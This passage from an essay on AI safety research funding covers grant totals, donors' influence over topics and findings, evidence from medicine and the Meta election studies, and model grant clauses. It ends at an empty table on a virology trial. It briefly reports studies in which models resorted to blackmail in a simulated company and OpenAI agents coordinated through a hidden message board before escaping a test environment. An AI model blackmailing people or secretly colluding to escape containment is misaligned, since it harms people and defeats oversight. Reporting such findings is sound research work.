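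Even the overall figure is uncertain. A BusinessDay column says Coefficient passed $1 billion in 2025 and expected to grow by half in 2026, to roughly $1.5 billion. Berger later told Smith that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in all of the previous year. The higher figure is probably better because it is more recent and based partly on money already spent.

In November 2025, Coefficient granted the nonprofit Redwood Research about $36.6 million, nearly three times the total for OpenAI's 2026 cash programs and four times everything the AI Safety Fund has awarded. If Redwood spends the money over three years, the grant will provide about as much per year as OpenAI gave to all its outside grantees in 2026.

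The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $19.86 million from its 2024 round, more than its own estimate of $5 million to $15 million. Some of the grants might still have fallen through, and the money covers much more than research. Recipients include policy groups, a journalism fellowship, a magazine and the Charter Cities Institute.

By a rough classification, 12 of the recipients mainly do technical safety research or train people to do it, including FAR.AI, Apollo Research, METR and MATS. The fund recommended about $3.3 million for them. Adding the Center for AI Safety, which does both research and advocacy, brings the total to about $4.4 million, less than a quarter of the round. Counting the full $19.86 million as research funding therefore overstates the amount by a factor of four or more. Coefficient's total must also overstate research funding, probably by more.

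Some philanthropic funds publish less than the developers do. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, but its page gives no total. Longview offers people considering donations of over $100,000 a report on the fund's payments. Schmidt Sciences' funding is also hard to measure, because much of its known support goes into shared funds that don't say how much each donor gave. Among those contributions, the only documented amount is the $1 million that a Schmidt charity gave to the AI Safety Fund.

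The Alignment Project is a better measure of public grant funding than a government institute's budget, which also covers the institute's own staff and tests. The project's £27 million is about $36 million, or $18 million a year if the projects it funds last two years, but developers and charities supplied an unknown part of it.

These figures cover different years and purposes, so they can't be added into a total for the field, but they allow a rough comparison. The Redwood grant and the research part of Tallinn's 2024 round come to at least $40 million, more than three times OpenAI's cash grants for 2026. Philanthropy quite likely pays for several times as much outside safety research as the developers do, though the gap is smaller if the Redwood money has to last for years.

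### How much philanthropy depends on AI shares

Philanthropic money and developer money are not fully separate, because the people behind three of the largest sources of safety philanthropy have all owned part of a frontier developer. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, worth $124 million, and named Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient's founding donors.

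Anthropic's success didn't necessarily pay for their grants. Smith reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from the couple's Facebook fortune. Tallinn and Schmidt were already rich too. But Anthropic's value has risen so much since 2021 that even a small stake could now matter to a donor's budget. The totals above don't show how much of the money came from AI shares, or whether the donors have sold theirs.

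Coefficient's other donors are also becoming more important. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, Tuna said that people other than her and Moskovitz provided more than $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025. That is about a fifth of the year's total. According to Smith, Coefficient is a favorite of Anthropic's executives, so more of its money may well come from AI wealth in the future.

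AI company money also reaches nonprofits through employees' donations. Anthropic matches its employees' donations, and its third-quarter accounts include a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for the matching program. Without the charge, the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes an earlier charge of this kind as an early sign of the large sums about to reach nonprofits.

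Anthropic's charge is 160 times the size of OpenAI's cash programs for the year. If safety researchers eventually received just 1% of it, they would get $20 million, more than the AI Safety Fund has awarded in three years. Nobody has published how the donations divide between causes, so safety research's share could be much lower or higher than 1%.

The largest sums are still forecasts. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. TNW pointed out in September that the forecast depended on both listings.

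Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion, but OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. Even if the forecast is right, AI safety would compete for the money with every other cause. A 1% share of $37 billion would give safety research $370 million a year, or $185 million if share prices halved. Either amount would be far more than any developer's grant program provides now.

A fall in AI share prices would affect some donors more than others. A donor who sold shares years ago and holds the cash can keep giving through a crash. A charity promised $10 million in shares would lose $4 million if the price fell 40% before it could sell them. A grantee can gauge its risk by asking its funder whether the pledge is in shares or dollars, and whether the money is already in the bank.

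### Whether in-house work does more per dollar

A developer could reasonably argue that it gets more safety from hiring another researcher than from making a grant. Its own staff can study unreleased models and test a fix in the product. They also don't need months to apply for money and sign an agreement.

If we assume that an experienced in-house researcher costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, OpenAI's $12.5 million would hire 12 or 13 of them for a year, or support 83 graduate students on the terms of its Superalignment fellowship. Each researcher would have to achieve between six and seven times as much as a student to be the better use of the money. That's plausible for work on the internals of a secret model, but much less so for a mathematical proof or a survey of patients, where an in-house researcher has no special advantage.

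The argument also leaves out independence, which a company can't get from its own employees however much it spends. A large in-house budget therefore doesn't justify a small external one.

### Whether the field could use more money

The more serious doubt is whether there are enough good researchers to fund. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich by asking whether there are enough "talented operators" to absorb the coming donations. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. If good researchers are scarce, more grants could mostly raise salaries or pay for weaker projects.

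The number of rejected applications seems to show the opposite, but it is weak evidence on its own. An expression of interest takes little effort to write, the same team may apply to several funds, and some of the rejected proposals were surely bad.

The Alignment Project's shortlist is much better evidence. Of its 101 proposals, 41 didn't win grants. Funding them at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million ($25 million). Some presumably failed on merit at the final review. But if OpenAI's gift went to projects that had already passed review, as the company said it would, AISI had more good proposals than money before the gift arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round exceeded the top of its estimate by almost $5 million, which also suggests that there were more good proposals than the planned funding could cover.

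Funds could settle much of this by publishing the total cost of the proposals that reviewers wanted to support but couldn't. New donors could also use that number to decide how much to give.

Until they do, $25 million is a reasonable upper estimate of what one well-run call for proposals left unfunded. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much in two hours. If each gave 0.1% of its revenue, they would provide about $108 million a year, three times the funding in the Alignment Project's first round. The field probably couldn't spend all of that well in the first year, because new groups need time to hire and funds would need more reviewers. A developer that wanted to give more could start by funding the proposals that reviewers have already approved, and commit to raising the sum each year as more proposals pass review.

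## How donors can influence topics, recipients and findings

OpenAI's cash grants for 2026 amount to less than three hours of its revenue, but grants that are trivial to the donor can still determine what a researcher works on. A graduate student funded by a developer for a year spends that year on a question the developer was willing to fund.

The crudest way for a donor to influence findings is to press a scientist to change a result, but a donor can also change what a whole field finds without pressing anyone. A company can fund honest scientists whose views and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

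Selective renewal can quickly change which methods get funded. Suppose 100 honest researchers hold grants, and half of them use methods that tend to make AI models look safe. Each year the funder renews 80% of the grants in that half and 60% of the others. After three renewals, about 26 researchers in the first half and 11 in the second still have grants. The share of funded researchers using methods that favor the donor has risen from 50% to about 70%, even though nobody has altered a finding.

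### Influence over the subject

The wording of a call for proposals probably has the widest effect, because few people write a proposal on a question the call leaves out. The best-documented case is the American tobacco industry's research council. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the people who decided the council's grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that accepted that smoking is dangerous or nicotine is addictive, and funded basic cancer research instead. Much of that research was good science, and by 1986 the council could cite more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers.

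An outsider can check a call for proposals by writing down the three or four findings that would harm the donor most, then looking for a listed topic that could produce them. OpenAI's mental health call does badly on this test because it didn't directly include the question of whether heavy chatbot use makes some people ill. That doesn't prove bad intent, since every call leaves things out. The omission would be stronger evidence if the same question were missing from several of a donor's calls in a row.

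A call for proposals can also shift attention from the product to its users. Fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, and Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible for polarization than its algorithm was. OpenAI's mental health topics don't fit this pattern, because several concern how its models should respond.

Eligibility rules can exclude critics without mentioning them. The AI Safety Fund's deployed-models rule, for example, prevented applicants from studying a model before its release. A fair check is to take five published studies that embarrassed the donor and ask whether their authors could have applied under the fund's rules using the same methods. If none could, the rules exclude qualified researchers as well as unqualified ones.

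### Influence over the recipients

A donor that invites applicants can leave out its critics. When Meta worked with academics to study the effects of its platforms on the 2020 US election, the two lead academics already had ties to the company. These two could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project.

Over time this can concentrate support on a few people. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) counted how many years each of 1,210 authors had worked with or received money from a social media company. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. In an AI safety fund, the comparable sign is a high share of grant winners who had already worked for the donor, written papers with its staff or held one of its grants. That could also mean that the donor backs people who have done good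 work before, so it helps to know who else applied.

Reviewers matter because they can reject work by people with no ties to the donor. In the same study, 34% of the academics who edited social media papers for top journals had a company tie recent enough to disclose, compared with 21% of authors. None of the published papers disclosed an editor's tie. Editors with company ties also handled papers by their own recent co-authors, and the researchers found no cases of editors without ties doing so.

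The obvious thing to check is whether a fund names its reviewers and their recusals. If it does, an outsider should read the reviewers' CVs rather than rely on a database search. Bak-Coleman and West's team compared CVs with public funding records for editors and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

Selection compounds when grants are renewed, as in the example above. The prospect of renewal also gives a grantee a reason to keep the donor happy between awards. If a funder published the list of grants that came up for renewal and marked the ones it renewed, outsiders could compare what the two groups had found. Without the list, a grantee whose funding stopped shortly after they published a critical paper is worth contacting, but one such case proves very little. There is little research on how scientists themselves see this. *The 'snowball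 effect'*, an interview study about alcohol-industry funding early in a career, notes that little work has examined how researchers decide whether to seek such funding.

### Influence while the work is under way

A developer that controls access to a model can affect a study long after funding it. The independent observer of Meta's election project called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta had to approve every experimental design. Researchers later learned that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on the platform during the study. In an earlier Meta project, academics waited almost two years for data and published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from the data. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team found no sign that the error was deliberate. The academics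 had no other data to check Meta's against, and researchers who study a model through its developer's API are in much the same position.

A careful paper states which version of the model the authors used, who approved the design, and whether the developer saw the results first. Anthropic did better than Meta on this point in its data-access pilot, because it told the researchers what it had changed.

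The prospect of a job with a donor influences people whether or not they have a grant. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. This influence may be weakening for new graduates. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) records a 22% rise in new AI PhDs in the US and Canada from 2022 to 2024, and reports that the new PhDs took jobs in academia instead of industry. These figures may not apply to safety research, which is a small part of AI, and Anthropic hires many of its own fellows. An outsider can count how many of a fund's grantees and reviewers join the donor within, say, two years.

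Self-censorship is the hardest form of donor influence to see, because a researcher who drops an idea leaves no rejected proposal or angry email. In social media research, fear of losing data access may make scientists less willing to publish work based on data they collected without the company's permission. AI safety researchers who need an account for their next project could easily feel the same.

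The best way to detect self-censorship is an anonymous survey that asks grantees which ideas they dropped and why. Nobody seems to have published one for developers' safety grants. The closest recent work is *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study in which some experts on AI safety and ethics doubted the rigor and neutrality of research that companies produce. The interviews are evidence of distrust, but they don't show how often anyone held back a finding.

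### How much AI research has company money behind it

The most quoted figures come from Abdalla and Abdalla. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Faculty | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
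| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Counting graduate funding and any past job, including internships, raises the share among the ethics authors to 32 of 33 known cases (97%).

The "unknown" column is large, so the true share for ethics authors could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The four universities are among the richest in the field. The count covers a whole career, so a single award from ten years ago puts someone in the first column. The ethics authors were also no more likely to have company money than AI faculty in general, which suggests that companies were funding AI researchers widely rather than singling out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that companies intended to distort anything. They point out that the tobacco industry's intentions became known only because lawsuits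 forced the release of its internal documents.

Gnewuch and Ruas used a narrower measure, counting papers whose acknowledgements thanked a company for funding. They covered about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 the average was 10%, while public and nonprofit funders supported 51%. These figures are minimums because authors can leave a funder out, and the data stop before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

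Half of the faculty at top departments have taken company money at some point, but only about a tenth of conference papers acknowledge any. These figures are compatible because the first better reflects researchers' relationships with companies, while the second better reflects who paid for a given result. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but takes no position on whether the conflicts did any harm.

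About 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of those with none. Better computing resources or better-known authors could explain the gap, so it isn't evidence of bias. But because company-funded papers are more often highly cited, any bias in them would spread further.

None of these studies isolates safety research, and none compares what funded and unfunded researchers found.

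### The closest field with better data

In social media research, as in AI safety, the companies under study hold the data. Bak-Coleman and West's team took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They checked whether each author had received money from, worked with or been employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

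They found such a tie in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have spotted it in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties. The authors may not have meant to hide anything, because many scientists seem to think an old grant or a joint paper doesn't count as a competing interest.

AI policy has a similar problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included Meta's vice president for AI research.

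The social media study also sorted the papers by subject. In three of the five groups, about half the papers had company ties, as would be expected if ties made no difference. But ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, which is about users, and rare in work on how platforms themselves shape behavior, which is about the product. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but researchers who dislike the companies may also prefer to study platforms and avoid company money. The study can't separate the two explanations.

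### The safety topics that companies favor

Nobody has done the same for AI safety grants, but there is a count of companies' own safety papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
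| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and unlearning | 14% |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1% |
| Risks among many AI systems | 0% |
| Control of models that nobody trusts | 0% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding.)

Delaney and colleagues attribute the pattern to companies' incentives, which depend on reputation, regulation, and whether the research also makes the product more useful. Training on human feedback meets the last condition because it makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer. They expected three subjects to stay neglected without outside funding: deliberately misaligned test models, risks that arise among many AI systems, and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start).

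The list is two years old and covers only published work, and a company may keep research private for good reasons. But it can still be compared with the work developers have paid outsiders to do. OpenAI's Superalignment call focused on supervision and interpretability, topics on which the companies were already publishing. Google DeepMind's 2026 call instead funded work on risks among many agents, a topic on which the list included no papers. A developer's grants can therefore narrow or widen a field, and it's worth checking which they do before assuming they narrow it.

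Some risks may be missing from both the research companies do themselves and the research they fund. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and technical researchers overlook two harms of ordinary AI use, addiction and the loss of skills. Confirming either harm would be expensive for a company, because the remedy could be for people to use its product less.

### What medicine has found

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship on results for decades. The standard summary is Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It covers 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors.

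| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favor the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not stated |

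A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favored a drug, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The interval for harms is so wide that the true effect could go in either direction. The last row shows that the conclusions of company-sponsored papers were less likely to match their data.

Company studies were no worse on most standard quality checks and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Readers therefore can't detect this bias by looking for sloppy methods.

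Drug companies could get favorable results from the trials they fund without biasing them, because they pay to test drugs they already have reason to think are good. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial.

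Most of the gap arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was also smaller after leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had rigged the dose, length or choice of patients.

The main source on how sponsors influence research agendas is Alice Fabbri and colleagues' review of 36 articles, which the University of Sydney (2018) summarized. Nineteen articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies favor questions about things they can sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed plans to reshape whole fields. The other ten asked researchers about sponsorship, and the researchers generally knew it could affect their choice of topic.

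*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the food industry's research projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Lack of exercise is a real problem, so each project could be honest and useful even though the projects together drew attention away from the sponsors' products.

### What carries over to AI safety

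Of the findings from other fields, those on how donors influence research agendas apply best to developer-funded AI safety grants. This influence requires only that the donor have a commercial interest and some say over topics, which is true of most developers' programs.

The kind of publication bias seen in drug trials applies less to ordinary cash grants. A drug company usually owns its trial data and can withhold a bad result, whereas a university that receives a gift from OpenAI owns its results and normally needs nobody's consent to publish them. However, AI safety has no general register of planned studies, so outsiders are unlikely to notice if a grantee quietly drops a project.

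Drug companies also tend to run the trials they pay for. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 company-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academics entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor. This arrangement is very different from a cash grant to a university laboratory, but closer to a fellowship with company mentors or a study on data that only the developer can open.

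AI safety studies could make unfair comparisons too. A 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Similarly, an AI study might test a new safeguard only against weak attacks, or use a donor's credits to test the donor's models but not its rivals'.

The biggest difference is that the sponsor of a drug trial clearly prefers one result, while a donor to safety research often doesn't. OpenAI, for example, has no reason to prefer one theorem about training over another. The risk ratio of 1.27 is therefore almost useless for judging donors' influence on findings in theory or interpretability. It is more useful for studies of whether a product harms people or a safeguard works, because the donor clearly prefers one answer.

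Independent scrutiny is harder in AI than in medicine in one respect, because researchers need the owner's permission to examine the internals of a closed model. In medicine, anyone with a license can buy a rival's drug and test it, and regulators can demand the trial data.

Shared funding may slightly reduce donors' influence on findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of trials with mixed funding. The mixed-funding rate is still high, and because the two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment, the difference is only weak support for funds like the Alignment Project.

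### The case for worrying less

Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and a call for proposals written without their input could waste money on problems they have already solved. Several of the experts in *Studying People to Study AI* worried about companies' influence, but *Studying People to Study AI* also stresses the value of companies' research talent and data on real use. This is a good reason to ask developers which problems matter, but a much weaker reason to let them choose who gets the grants, since reviewers with no stake in the results can work from a developer's list of problems just as easily.

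Defenders also point out that safety researchers would worry about AI without company money. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the concern to sell their products. It doesn't show whether their grants affect which safety questions people study, since researchers who sincerely fear extinction may still choose the questions that have funding.

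Shared goals may make a donor's influence harder to notice. If a grantee and a donor both want safe AI, the grantee has little reason to be on guard when they disagree about a narrower question, such as whether a particular model is ready for release.

The best argument for the defense is that people with developers' money or access have published bad news about developers:

- SecureBio used AI Safety Fund money to build a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored expert virologists.
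- Anthropic's fellows found that models from several developers, including Anthropic, would resort to blackmail in a simulated company.
- Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a hidden message board before they broke out of their test environment. TNW reported that one researcher from Redwood and two from METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises for this investigation.

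These cases show that developers don't suppress every unwelcome finding. They are weaker evidence that donors don't influence the choice of topics. The AI Safety Fund's donors wanted tests for biological risk, so the virology result addressed a topic they had chosen. A warning that models are dangerously capable also hurts a developer's business less than a finding that its product makes customers ill, and it may even impress some buyers. The blackmail study is stronger evidence, because it made the donor's own model look untrustworthy. In the OpenAI case, Redwood runs on charitable money, so the investigation is better evidence of what happens when a developer grants access to people it doesn't fund than of how grants affect research.

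A tougher test would be a developer's grant that led to a paper saying the donor had broken its own safety policy or should withdraw a profitable product. None of the grants covered so far has publicly produced such a paper. Perhaps nobody proposed a study of this kind, or someone did and didn't get the money.

### Other funders have interests too

Governments and charities also find some conclusions unwelcome. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers from 104 trials on subjects like diet, smoking and alcohol about whether a funder had tried to suppress or alter their findings. Eighteen percent reported at least one attempt. The rate was 28% for government agencies whose main job isn't research and 19% for dedicated public research agencies. Nobody with only industry or charitable funding reported an attempt.

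The survey doesn't establish that companies are the safer donors, because the groups were small and the differences could easily be chance. It also reached only people who had published, so it missed any trial that a funder had completely suppressed. But it does show that moving a fund to a government department doesn't remove the problem, particularly if the department has a policy to defend. The British government, for example, wants wider use of AI and might not welcome a study critical of it.

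Charities' money and staff may also have close ties to AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations that wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. It traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organization had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and a program director at Longview Philanthropy. The United Nations also acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported the panel's links to donors who had financed AI companies.

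Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a "reasonable person" outside the organization would have materially less trust in METR's assessment if METR published the full details. The test is sensible for an evaluator to apply, but it measures trust rather than accuracy. A map of connections can't show that any evaluation was wrong, and someone who has left OpenAI may be its best-informed critic. The map is most useful for finding cases where the donor, the evaluator and the company are all connected to the same person, because those are the ones where an independent check would be worth paying for.

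### What nobody has shown

There is no public evidence that a developer has steered or withheld an AI safety grant because of what the research was likely to find. The records that would settle the matter are private, so any claim either way is a guess, and claims that it has happened are based on other industries. The tobacco industry's council began work in 1954, and its motives stayed hidden until litigation in the 1990s.

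There are still too few developer-funded safety studies to detect statistically whether the funding shifts their findings, even if the effect is as large as that of industry sponsorship on drug results. Suppose that half of all independently funded safety studies reach conclusions a developer would like, and that developers' grants shift this share as much as sponsorship does in drug research. An 80% chance of detecting the shift would require about 200 developer-funded studies and 200 independently funded ones. The AI Safety Fund has made 23 awards and the Alignment Project 60, and many of those projects have no result that a developer would clearly like or dislike.

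Reading the rejected proposals would be quicker. The Alignment Project is the best place to start, because a government body runs it and its rules allowed donors to score applications. The 41 shortlisted proposals that didn't win are too few for statistical analysis, but one person could read them all in a couple of weeks. That person could compare the expert reviewers' scores with any the donors gave, and check whether any proposal that threatened a donor's interests lost despite scoring well with the experts.

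## Writing grant terms on publication, data and review

A developer may have the power to interfere with a study even if it doesn't want to use it. This power usually comes from the grant agreement, often from a clause with a reasonable purpose, such as protecting privacy or limiting legal risk. Researchers have the most leverage over these clauses before they sign.

### Six clauses to check

The wording here is illustrative, and a university's lawyers would tighten it.

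| Clause | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The grantee may publish any result without the funder's consent, and must post a report within a year of finishing | The funder encourages publication |
| Prior review | The funder has 30 days to comment on a draft, and can require cuts only for listed reasons | The grantee needs the funder's approval, which the funder will not unreasonably withhold |
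| Ownership | The grantee owns its data, code and results, and gives the funder a license to use them | The funder owns what it paid for |
| Models and data | The funder provides a named model version and dataset until a year after publication | The funder provides access at its discretion |
| Termination | The funder can stop only for fraud, misuse of money or failure to do the work | The funder can stop if the project may cause it harm |
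| Disclosure | Papers list all money, credits, data and staff help, and anyone who could require changes | Papers thank the funder for its support |

Grant terms that only encourage publication leave the grantee free to publish or not. If the result is unwelcome to the funder and the grantee hopes for another grant, the grantee can drop the paper without breaking any promise, and outsiders may never learn that there was a result. Requiring the grantee to post a report prevents this.

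Under the weak review clause, the funder can delay a paper without refusing permission, by asking for more checks until a conference deadline has passed. Few researchers would sue over that. A time limit solves the problem if the grantee can publish once it expires. The listed grounds for review also have to be narrow. Accuracy, one of the grounds in Anthropic's agreements for the studies of Claude conversations, is too broad. It would be safer to treat a funder's comments on accuracy as advice that the researcher can reject.

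A developer that owns a test it paid for can stop the grantee from running it on the next model or giving it to a regulator. A non-exclusive license is much safer, because it lets the funder use the work without stopping others from using it. The Alignment Project takes roughly this kind of license.

Discretionary access can end a study halfway through if the company suspends the researcher's account or retires the model.

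OpenAI's 2023 cybersecurity terms contain a weak termination clause, because a finding that a product is dangerous arguably puts the company at risk of harm. A funder needs to be able to stop paying for work that isn't happening, but the agreement should list the acceptable reasons for termination, require the funder to pay salaries through a notice period, and preserve the right to publish after funding ends.

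A line thanking the funder is too vague to be useful. It could describe a $5,000 gift of credits, or a project in which the funder picked the topic, supplied the data and edited the draft.

A small group may not be able to get the strong version of all six terms. The right to publish is the one to hold out for, because a researcher who can publish freely can also tell readers what was wrong with the other terms.

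### The Meta election studies

The best record of how such terms work in practice comes from Meta's collaboration with outside academics on the 2020 US election. In some experiments, people stopped using Facebook or Instagram, or saw posts in date order instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer for three years. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) questioned him in detail about who controlled what.

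Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company and controlled how the papers interpreted and presented the results. They also had a say in the research design, though Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and ruled out experiments with new features that might change how Facebook worked.

The academics' rights over data were much weaker. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. Meta refused one group's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the group's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the group could have used network data, because another paper in the project was using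 a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

A grant agreement can reduce this risk by requiring the company to list all the data it holds on the subject before the researchers finish designing their study. Otherwise, the researchers can ask only for data they already suspect exists.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds and accounts first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyze, which was a good scientific reason to start with them. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization, while papers on broader questions were still unfinished. An agreement should therefore leave the order and timing of publication to the researchers.

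The worst dispute was over publicity. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do little to cause harmful polarization. Meta wanted to release this statement before the papers came out, but waited after the two lead academics objected strongly. Hendrix reports that Wagner and *Science* both thought Clegg's claims went too far. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* describes the statement as "aggressive spin". None of the six clauses above would have prevented this dispute. A seventh could bar the funder from describing the findings until the paper is public, and require it to give the researchers a few days' notice of any statement it plans to make.

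### Independence by permission

Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had only "independence by permission" from Meta. He advised against using the project as a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, he also found that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the research's independence.

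The academics replied that they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Some participants agreed with part of Wagner's criticism. They were convinced that the access was valuable but opposed repeating the arrangement, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

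Meta's claim is too strong because researchers who need a company's permission to see data don't have full operational independence. The academics are right that they could write whatever they liked about the data they had, but that doesn't answer Wagner's main point, which is that Meta decided what data they could see.

The academics' best defense is that they couldn't have run these experiments without Meta. A researcher offered similar terms could reasonably accept them and describe the limits near the top of every paper. Refusing the company's money, as the academics did, is harder to copy because, as Wagner pointed out, researchers in many other countries couldn't afford their own assistants and press team.

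Disclosure should cover methods as well as funding. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of an exchange with some of the project's researchers, argues that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's classifiers and categories. Peer reviewers also can't judge that reliance if it isn't described in the paper. The same problem arises when AI safety researchers use the developer's software to decide which answers count as harmful.

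### The novice virology trial

In biology, the clause on prior review is the hardest to write because some findings may be dangerous to publish. A trial in the summer of 2025 shows how one group of funders handled this. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, paid researchers to test whether AI helps novices do virology tasks in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

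The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks they attended 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while a second group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They got safety training and some general practice with AI models but no instruction in the laboratory work, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

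Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
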